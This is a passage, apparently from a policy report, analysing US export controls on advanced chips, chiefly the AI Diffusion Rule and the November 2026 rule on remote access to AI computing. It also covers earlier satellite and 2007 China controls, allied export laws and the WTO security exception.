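Crosignani and colleagues also followed the Chinese companies that BIS listed. These companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at the foreign companies that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These allied competitors took some of the business that American firms had lost.

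The 2007 rule provides evidence on controls that use a list of goods. BIS proposed to cover 77 customs categories but dropped 18 after companies objected and officials reviewed the draft. Liu and colleagues followed Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 and compared them with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

The first group's purchases of controlled goods from the United States fell in value by 89.5% of their earlier average. Its purchases of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US supply. Meanwhile, its research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that supplied it with the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

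Other foreign suppliers gained from the listings but not from the 2007 rule. This is probably because BIS considered foreign availability when it chose which goods to keep on the 2007 list, so those goods were harder to find outside the United States. A listed company loses access to American goods of every kind but can buy substitutes for many of them in Europe or Japan.

The import figures cover several years after the rule, and the research response grew over time, which is consistent with Chinese suppliers having won customers permanently. The increase in patents does not prove this, because a patent is a sign of effort and many never lead to a product.

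A government can also limit the cost of a list by shortening it before it takes effect, as BIS did with the 2007 rule. Between 2000 and 2006, the 59 categories that BIS kept made up 6.2% of China's imports from the United States, and the 18 it dropped made up 4.2%, so the cut removed about two-fifths of the trade the draft would have covered. The actual saving was smaller, because customs categories are broader than entries on the control list.

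### Does lost revenue mean less research?

ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to pay for new generations of chips, so closing China to American companies weakens their research. In November 2025 it estimated that losing all sales to China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in the first year. Their research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24%, and the industry would support about 80,000 fewer jobs.

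This estimate is for a complete break with China, which is much broader than any rule the United States has adopted. American companies still sell China large quantities of ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances. The two dollar figures also imply that companies cut research by about 18 cents for every dollar of lost sales and find no other customers. ITIF receives funding from technology companies, as many Washington think tanks do.

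In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group, in work for the Semiconductor Industry Association, predicted that American chip companies would lose 16% of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share within three to five years under the narrow Entity List restrictions of the time. Under a broader policy, a complete ban on sales to China, they would lose 37% of revenue and 18 points of market share. The controls became much stricter after that, yet the association still put the American share at about half of the world market in 2024, slightly higher than in 2020. The forecast did not account for the AI boom, which raised sales far more than the controls reduced them.

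Nvidia's spending suggests that research budgets do not depend on Chinese sales in a fixed way. Its operating expenses, most of which go on research, rose 57% in the year to October 2026, when China provided about 2% of its data-centre revenue. A company growing this fast can pay for its research without China. Nvidia, the largest U.S. chip company, so far shows no sign of the harm that Steinfeld warns of in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 law journal article. Steinfeld writes that the combination of export controls and domestic subsidies could end up "devastating the domestic U.S. chip industry".

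Smaller suppliers without such a boom may fare differently. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, but they did not measure research spending, and some of the employees who lost their jobs may have been researchers.

Peer-reviewed evidence on the costs of the chip rules is still scarce. The 2007 study is also a working paper. A 2024 article by Han, Jiang and Mei in *Management Science* is peer-reviewed, but it deals mainly with Chinese companies. Crosignani and colleagues cite it as evidence that American controls encouraged Chinese innovation.

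### Commercial satellites

In the mid-1990s American satellite makers helped China investigate failed launches of rockets carrying their satellites. Congress concluded that this help could improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 it moved all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list, so from March 1999 the United States controlled them as weapons.

The new rule had no performance threshold. A simple television satellite needed the same kind of State Department licence as a spy satellite, and so did a small part for either, even if the buyer was in France or Canada. The munitions rules also have no minimum-content exemption, so a single American part brought a foreign satellite under American control. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by advertising a satellite without American parts, which China could launch on its own rockets.

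The government twice surveyed companies about what the rule had cost them. The Air Force and the Commerce Department published the first survey in 2007, and BIS published the second in 2014. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, made its own estimate in 2012.

| Estimate | Period | Lost sales | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force and Commerce | 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion | About $590 million |
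| BIS | 2009–2012 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $250 million to $500 million |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | About $2 billion |

According to the 2007 survey, the industry's compliance costs were about $50 million a year, less than a tenth of the sales companies reported losing. Small companies found the burden heavier because a licence takes much the same work for a small order as for a large one.

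The association's estimate is at least three times as high as the official ones. It could hardly have reached that figure without blaming the rule for most of the industry's lost market share. The association says the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, but the rule did not take effect until 1999. Orders for commercial satellites also collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2000 and 2001, and European governments had been supporting their own manufacturers for decades. With only a few dozen large satellites on order worldwide in a typical year, a handful of contracts could change the shares considerably.

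In the official surveys, companies could report the contracts they knew they had lost, but not the customers who never asked for a price because they wanted to avoid American licensing. Companies also had a reason to exaggerate their losses, since they wanted Congress to change the law.

Congress let the President relax the rule in 2013. From November 2014 the munitions list kept only satellites and parts with specified capabilities, such as a camera with an aperture wider than 0.35 metres, a threshold officials raised to 0.50 metres in 2017. BIS took over control of the rest. Sales to China remained forbidden, so the government kept almost all of what Congress had wanted in 1998. Much of the earlier cost had come from requiring munitions licences for sales to friendly countries.

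The satellite reform used performance limits to narrow a control, while the AI chip rules used them to cover a wide range of products.

### Why nobody has a price for breadth

The annual cost of a control in lost profit is roughly:

lost profit = covered sales × share lost × share not replaced × profit margin

A control's breadth directly affects only the value of the sales it covers. Suppose a broad threshold covers $10 billion of an exporter's sales. The exporter loses half of them but replaces 80% of the lost sales with orders from other customers, so it ends up $1 billion short. A targeted list covers only $2 billion of sales, but the exporter loses all of them and replaces none. With the same profit margin, the targeted list costs the exporter twice as much.

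Nvidia since 2023 is closer to the first case, except for the H20, and the suppliers in the New York Fed study are closer to the second. The makers of chipmaking tools avoided much of the loss by selling more to Chinese factories that the lists did not cover.

No study has separated the effect of a control's breadth from the effects of its other terms. Nvidia lost access to China during the fastest growth in its history, the Fed researchers studied large buyers rather than product categories, and the satellite rule changed the licensing agency, the treatment of parts and the position of allies at once. The 2007 rule may offer the best chance of a cleaner test. Liu and colleagues used it to study Chinese importers, but researchers could also compare American makers of the 59 controlled categories with makers of the 18 that BIS dropped, since both groups faced the same Chinese market in the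 same years. However, BIS considered the size of American exports when it chose which categories to drop, so the choice was not random.

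## What happens when a computing threshold is applied to friendly countries?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip at home can look for one in another country. A trader there can buy the chip and resell it to China without a licence, which is illegal. Or the Chinese company can rent the chip's computing power over the internet, which was generally legal until November 2026. Both routes often run through countries friendly to the United States, so the US government has twice written rules that extend its chip limit to them.

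Renting chips was legal because BIS controls exports and did not count cloud computing as an export. It took that position in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From 2023 an exporter needed a licence to sell an H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a Malaysian data centre could buy the same chip and rent it to that subsidiary. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models this way in Southeast Asia.

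Illegal resale is harder to measure. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to 1 million chips.

Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. But servers arriving from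 Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they think only AI chips can explain.

The researchers put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The figures suggest large-scale diversion but cannot show which chips were in the servers or whether a particular shipment had a licence. The researchers also believe the largest flow to China comes from the United States. Some of that flow may be lawful, because Nvidia's licensed H200s pass through the United States on their way to China.

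### A quota for most of the world

The Biden administration responded by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It kept the existing performance threshold for deciding which chips to control and sorted their destinations into three groups.

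| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that certify they will follow the rules |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Malaysia | Licences up to a national quota |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Includes China and Russia | Presumption of denial, as before |

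The exemption for close allies depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was building, so a Polish company could not use it for a data centre in Germany.

The quota for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the conversion is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

About 14,000 B300s would have filled a country's quota. The quota limited how many chips were in a country at one time, so the country could replace any that broke or left. Every country had the same quota, which allowed roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. A government could double its quota by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances.

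Many chips would not have counted towards the quota, because BIS created separate allowances for small orders and for trusted companies:

| Allowance | TPP | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 480 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 14,100 |
| Trusted national company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 11,300 |
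| Trusted national company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 90,400 |

Small orders needed a certificate from the buyer but no licence. A data-centre operator from outside the embargoed group had to accept security conditions and pass a review by several departments to become a trusted national company. A single approved company could eventually have installed more than six times a country's quota of computing power in that country.

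Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a broader status that let them build almost anywhere. Companies with this status had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the top group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, but no more than 250,000 across the middle group.

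### The case for counting chips in friendly countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned from the fact that training the most capable models takes very large clusters of advanced chips. A country without such a cluster cannot train a frontier model, though it can still train smaller ones and use models made elsewhere. BIS had restricted even small numbers of chips to China because it thought the Chinese military could use them, but in other countries it was worried about large numbers.

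It gave two main reasons for the worry. The first was that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is in an allied country. The second was that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips where no licence was needed. If BIS had restricted only the countries where it had found diversion, buyers could have moved to another. A worldwide licence requirement would also let officials see where the chips were going.

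BIS made the allowances for trusted companies because it accepted that the benefits of AI would not spread unless trustworthy foreign companies could buy chips in large numbers, and that American developers might need to build abroad to stay ahead.

BIS based the size of those allowances on a forecast, setting them about 12 months behind the cluster it thought a developer would need for the most advanced models. The allowance for the end of 2025 equals about 100,000 H100s, so BIS was assuming that the most advanced models had required that many a year earlier. xAI built a cluster of about that size in 2024. The allowance then rose on a published schedule, to eight times its starting level by 2027. Companies could plan around the schedule, but it would have been wrong if clusters grew faster or slower than BIS expected.

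The small-order exception was the weakest part of the design. A smuggler with ten front companies could in principle have bought 17,000 H100s a year. BIS required exporters to report shipments above about 200 H100s, which might have exposed the pattern, but only after the chips had left.

### The objections

The country groups split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the middle one. When the administration announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The Polish government also objected. Poland is a NATO member and buys advanced weapons from the United States, but under the rule it would face limits on American civilian chips.

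Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The company also complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. That was misleading, because BIS had widened an existing licence exception so that, almost everywhere outside the embargoed group, it covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's broader complaint was stronger, because until then it had been able to sell to most of the middle group without seeking permission.

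ITIF argued that the rule pressed other countries to choose between the United States and China, and that many might choose China because only Washington was threatening to cut them off.

China could not have supplied many of the countries under quota in 2025. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,800, so a country would have needed about 62,000 of them to match its American quota. Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year, enough to cover three countries and leave few for China. ITIF's argument is more convincing over a longer period, because governments plan data centres years ahead and Huawei's output is growing.

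It is also unclear how many countries would have reached the quota. Buying 50,000 H100s at around $30,000 each would have cost $1.5 billion, excluding the data centres to house them. Malaysia was attracting projects on that scale, but most countries in the middle group were not. For them, the main burdens would have been paperwork and uncertainty about what would replace the quota after 2027.

### Eighteen months on the books

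Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and in the middle of that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allies before the decision. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain.

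The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, which confused companies. The rule had rewritten older provisions as well as adding new ones, so they could not tell which parts still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the confusion may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences. Administration officials disputed that there had been any gap. BIS tried to end the argument in May 2026 with a statement confirming that such sales needed a licence.

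When BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, it kept two parts: an exception for companies that make or store chips abroad, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### The limit on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included the repeal in the rule it released on 16 November 2026 and put into effect three days later. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical shipments.

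An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. In chips, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

For the B300, it is about 214 chips, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The Diffusion Rule's per-country quota was 66 times as large.

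DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a total TPP of about 32 million, so a data centre would now need a licence to rent DeepSeek a cluster that size. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the same training would have taken about five months instead of two on the 760 chips allowed without a licence. The limit therefore slows training on the scale of 2024 without preventing it, but is a much greater obstacle to training today's largest models.

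Operators have to add up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator has three linked sites and rents 300 H100s at each to Chinese customers. No site is over the limit, but the total is 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP, so the operator's supplier needs a licence that it would not need if the sites were separate. A Chinese company could therefore still rent from many unconnected data centres, but this would work much better for running finished models than for training a large one, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

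How to count customers is less clear. BIS's explanation refers to computing power supplied both to "an entity" and to "companies", so an operator with fifty small Chinese clients could get very different totals depending on whether it counts each client separately or adds them together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the counting rules in their comments to BIS. It also advises operators to consider separating the equipment that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

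The control also covers changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for a Japanese client and later rents them to a Chinese one above the limit, the operator or owner must get a licence at that point. The control has no minimum for American content, so it still applies when the chips are built into a foreign server. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or stop. BIS will consider applications case by case.

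BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less of a security threat. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, obviously benefits. But the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, and the data centre's owner may be unable to tell which task they are running.

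A large gap remains because export controls apply when something leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The remote-access provision in Congress's annual defence bill might address this.

### Five countries and an American exclusion

The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting colleagues. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the companies involved.

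According to 황, an earlier draft reportedly listed seven countries, including South Africa and Norway. Less than two years earlier, Norway had been among the 18 close allies in the Diffusion Rule. Officials evidently disagreed, or changed their minds, about what makes a country risky. A stable ally with cheap electricity and few restrictions on tenants can be a convenient place for a Chinese company to rent computing capacity.

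Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new country licence, but they or their suppliers have to file reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore receive B300s in Malaysia without applying to BIS, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor there has to apply. The Diffusion Rule had treated Japanese and German companies almost the same as American ones.

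Small buyers in these countries may also be worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. A Singaporean university wanting 100 H100s could have used the rule's small-order exception. BIS appears to have removed that exception when it repealed most of the rule, in which case the university would need a licence.

### The first three weeks

Suppliers went further than BIS required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders during compliance reviews (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets*). Under the rule, they could have applied for licences, or shipped to American companies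 without one. They probably stopped all shipments because they could not yet tell which customers had Chinese tenants.

By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The total includes both permanent losses and deals that may go ahead once BIS grants licences. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market to investors, and no government has published a comparable figure.

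Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to the size of the affected market. The company recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but many customers use Singapore for invoicing and have the chips delivered elsewhere.

Banks also reacted quickly, suspending $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). Some operators are much more exposed. DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance. In October it arranged about $3.67 billion of further financing for its sites in Malaysia. 황 warns that operators like this could struggle to repay their loans if Chinese tenants leave, while those with a wider range of customers could replace them more easily.

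Some chips may have reached the buyers the rule was meant to exclude. Thousands of B300s reportedly came up for resale after the rule appeared, and a vendor in Shenzhen, China, said he also sold to Russians and Iranians (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). An operator that can no longer rent its chips to a Chinese customer has a reason to sell them, and the best price may come from a buyer who does not ask about licences. American officials at least had a chance of locating the chips while they were in a rented data centre.

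The affected governments have been cautious in public. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Nvidia opposed controls on overseas data centres before the rule. Companies and governments can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027.

Chinese companies had begun to react before the rule came out. Reuters reported on 12 November that large cloud providers and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia computing power abroad. Beijing had denounced the chip bills in Congress that summer, and it will have an early opportunity to retaliate against the new rule in January, when its two-month suspensions of measures against American companies run out. Washington's suspension of the affiliates rule ends at about the same time.

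### Which costs fell on allies and which on rivals?

In August 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the planned rule a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in its headline. The planned rule resembles the AI diffusion rule more in its method than in its target.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for | All destinations, with exemptions | Five added countries, and data centres abroad serving Chinese customers |
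| Computing power counted | Installed in a country or owned by a company | Supplied to customers from China and other embargoed countries |
| Main limit | 50,000 H100s per country | About 760 H100s per site or linked group |
| Companies with easiest access | American and from 18 allies | American |
| Enforcement | None | From 19 November 2026 |

Both rules count total computing power, which addresses the clustering problem that made the computer limits of the 1990s ineffective. Buyers can't get around the rules by linking weaker chips, because 3,000 A100s count the same as 950 H100s, at about 15 million TPP. The SCALE Act's 5% ceiling also counts total computing power.

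A limit on total computing power has to be counted against a particular user, and buyers can change how their chips are counted more easily than they can redesign a chip. They can divide orders among companies, use unconnected sites or hide a tenant's owner. Officials therefore need to know who is using the chips as well as how many there are. A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. If Nvidia's next generation is twice as fast as the B300, the limit of 12 million TPP will allow about 107 of those chips.

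Under the Diffusion Rule, most of the direct burden would have fallen on countries that were not rivals. The rule did not change how China itself was treated, so China would have lost only what it was getting through other countries. A Portuguese company, for example, would have needed permission because a chip in Portugal might eventually reach China. In return, BIS would have had a record of nearly every large cluster in the world, including those in countries where no one had yet found smuggling.

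The November rule puts more of the cost on Chinese developers, who lose a lawful source of advanced computing. They still have alternatives, and SemiAnalysis expects them to train more models inside China and run them abroad. The loss of rented chips also gives Beijing a reason to let in more of the H200s stored in Hong Kong, and Huawei will gain customers.

Friendly countries also bear economic costs, concentrated in a few places. Nvidia can send a server meant for Malaysia to Texas, but the owner of a half-finished data centre in Malaysia can't move it and still has to repay its debts. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) predicts that construction in the region will slow, after two years in which Chinese internet companies drove much of it. American cloud companies can keep expanding there without a country licence, so they may gain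 sites and non-Chinese customers from local competitors.

How much of this lasts depends on how quickly BIS handles licence applications. BIS had expected the H200 rule to add about 100 applications a year. Now every non-American buyer of advanced chips in five countries needs a licence, and existing operators with large Chinese tenants face the same deadline in February.

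## Which design is easier to justify to legislators, allies and trading partners?

The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world. Presidents of both parties have kept the performance threshold for chips going to China, with changes, since 2022. Both rules measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), so the difference in outcome probably came from which countries they covered and what reasons officials could give for them.

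### The case officials can make

Officials defending a targeted list can connect each item to a military use. In October 2020, an internal Dutch Ministry of Defence memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chipmaking technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. According to Allen and Goldston, American officials had reportedly shown Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the same danger in 2019. The argument was easy to follow because it mainly concerned one type of machine from one company.

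Officials can defend a threshold by saying that it names no company and applies one number to everyone. A control on a named product is harder to defend this way. But when the government restricted Nvidia's H20 by letter in April 2025, it also wrote to AMD and Intel, according to *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, a 2026 essay by Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China.

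Lists of buyers are especially likely to raise suspicions that officials are favouring or punishing particular companies. In February 2026 the Defense Department withdrew an updated list of Chinese "military companies" under pressure from the White House, Triolo reports. That list is separate from the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but it raises the same difficulty. If officials can remove a name for diplomatic reasons, outsiders will wonder whether they added others for the same reasons.

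Governments have to justify setting a threshold at a particular level. BIS set its 2022 limit for AI chips just below Nvidia's A100 and its 2026 limit just above AMD's MI325X, so the numbers were less neutral than they looked. Triolo objects to the manufacturing limits as well. In October 2022 BIS treated processors made at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, although leading factories were already making chips at 7 and 5. This is a fair complaint about the word "advanced" but a weaker objection to the limit, because a chip can be useful to an army long after the industry has adopted newer ones.

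Military usefulness does not determine where a list should stop, either. In the 1990s, officials found military uses for computers at every level of performance. A military use explains why an item is on the list, but not why a similar item was left off.

### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the new chip policy in two speeches in autumn 2022. In the first (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*, 2022), he abandoned the "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's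 *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

Sullivan adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" on 12 October, five days after BIS issued the first chip rule. The yard is the set of technologies a government restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he said that think tanks and universities had discussed the idea for years and the administration was now applying it. He was concerned about military uses, including weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems, and about mass surveillance.

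The two speeches support different policies. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to restrict anything that helps its rival catch up. A "small yard" policy restricts only technologies with a serious military use. Sullivan emphasised the small yard in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), which he delivered to economists and diplomats that April. He described the controls as limited to technology that "could tilt the military balance" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a technology blockade.

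Critics soon argued that the yard was growing. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, had said in October 2022 that the agency would look beyond semiconductors, according to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. CSET called its guide to the October 2023 rules *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence*. Triolo blames the September speech, in which Sullivan called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative. He argues that this definition puts whole supply chains inside the yard.

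This argument partly confuses the technologies Sullivan called important with those BIS restricted. There has never been an American threshold for wind turbines like the one for AI chips. But BIS did expand the chip controls. It added more types of equipment, then high-bandwidth memory, and by Triolo's count has listed more than a thousand Chinese firms since 2022. Some of these changes only restored the original scope, such as covering the A800 and H800, but the memory control and the Diffusion Rule extended it. The controls have also narrowed in places since 2025, as the United States has repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and granted licences for the H200.

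Triolo also complains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, and that supporters cannot say what the controls have achieved. He points out that Chinese developers have steadily released better AI models. These releases show that the controls did not stop the developers, but they do not show how fast the developers would have moved with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

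### What American law requires of a control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains its own version of the small yard. Under section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the government should use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. It may restrict goods that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and so harm American security. It may also restrict them to further foreign policy significantly or to meet international obligations. The same section sets further tests:

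- Controls should focus on "core technologies" and other items that could pose a serious security threat.
- Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness.
- Controls shared with other countries are the most effective. The government should limit unilateral ones, which generally work less well when buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.
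- Companies need to know clearly which items are covered, and officials need an efficient way to add and remove them.

Neither design is easier to justify on every count. A list is easier to confine to core technologies, while a threshold needs fewer updates. Officials can check foreign availability under either. With a list, they compare each item with its foreign equivalents, as they did when they cut 18 categories from the 2007 China rule. With a threshold, they compare the limit with the best foreign product. By 2025 Huawei was making a chip well above the American limit, but in numbers too small to call it widely available.

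A separate process, in section 1758 of the act, applies to emerging technologies. The U.S. Code requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. BIS has a team that also studies supply chains and foreign availability, according to its *Emerging Technology Division* page. The agency tried for a time to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" ones, but gave this up because the sorting had sometimes delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*.

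BIS does not have to use that process. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* points out that BIS has always had the power to impose unilateral controls for security or foreign policy reasons. A company that thinks a control fails the statutory tests has little chance in court. Steinfeld notes that the act exempts BIS from most of the usual rules on agency decisions, and that judges defer to the government on national security. The tests therefore matter mostly as arguments that legislators and companies can use against a rule. Even the stricter 1998 law on computer exports, which required a written justification for each change, did not stop a president from raising the limit.

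### What allied governments could copy

Allied governments can generally impose legal controls on an item that is not on any multilateral list, but few can impose them on a named buyer, as BIS does. The table summarises Allen and Goldston's findings from March 2025.

| Government | Can it control items outside the multilateral lists? | Can it name buyers? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, but member states can | Only through sanctions, which need unanimity |
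| Netherlands | Yes; chipmaking tools since 2023 | Only through EU sanctions |
| Germany | Yes; 20 items on its national list | Only through EU sanctions |
| Japan | Yes; 23 types of chipmaking tool in 2023 | Yes, for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| South Korea | Probably, since a change in the law in August 2024; not yet used for chip technology | Only those under UN sanctions |
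| Taiwan | Yes; 12 categories of chipmaking tool for China | Yes, through its own entity list |

Legally, a performance threshold is an entry on a control list like any other. The five governments below the EU in the table could therefore copy either an American threshold or an American description of a particular machine. The Dutch overlay limit for lithography machines is already a performance threshold.

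Allies would find the American treatment of China harder to copy than the American threshold. Only Taiwan has openly written a control that applies to China as a whole. German officials told Allen and Goldston that their controls apply in principle to all countries, and that singling one out requires sanctions. The Dutch trade minister called her country's policy "country-neutral" in 2023 and said officials judged each application separately. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial. An ally that sets the same threshold as the United States may therefore still allow more exports.

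No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for sending certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank study found that Japanese companies moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no such rule.

A military argument is also easier for allies to act on under their own laws. EU states can add items for public security or human rights, and Japan can act to protect international peace and security. An American official who can describe a weapon that depends on a machine gives these governments a reason they can use under those laws. The aim of keeping the largest possible lead over China fits them less well.

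Allied governments' reluctance is a bigger obstacle than limits on their legal powers, however. Former American officials say these governments often do not see the security case for controls aimed at China. After Russia invaded Ukraine, allied officials used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would need new laws. In March 2024 the United States asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping optical parts for chipmaking to China. Germany could have added the parts to its national list, but it was reluctant to stop the shipments.

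China has complained about allies' export controls even when the wording was neutral. In January 2025 Japan proposed adding 21 items to its list, including chipmaking tools. China's commerce ministry responded that certain countries had "generalized the concept of national security" to suppress China's chip industry. Beijing also protested Dutch additions that month, although they did not mention China.

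### The security exception in trade law

China challenged the October 2022 chip rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. Its complaint cited, among other provisions, two articles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods: Article I, which requires members to treat one another equally, and Article XI, which forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. A threshold applied to every country would largely avoid the Article I problem, but a licence requirement that blocks sales would still conflict with Article XI. The United States therefore needs the treaty's security exception under either design.

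That exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, two of which could apply to chips. One is trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The other is a war or "other emergency in international relations".

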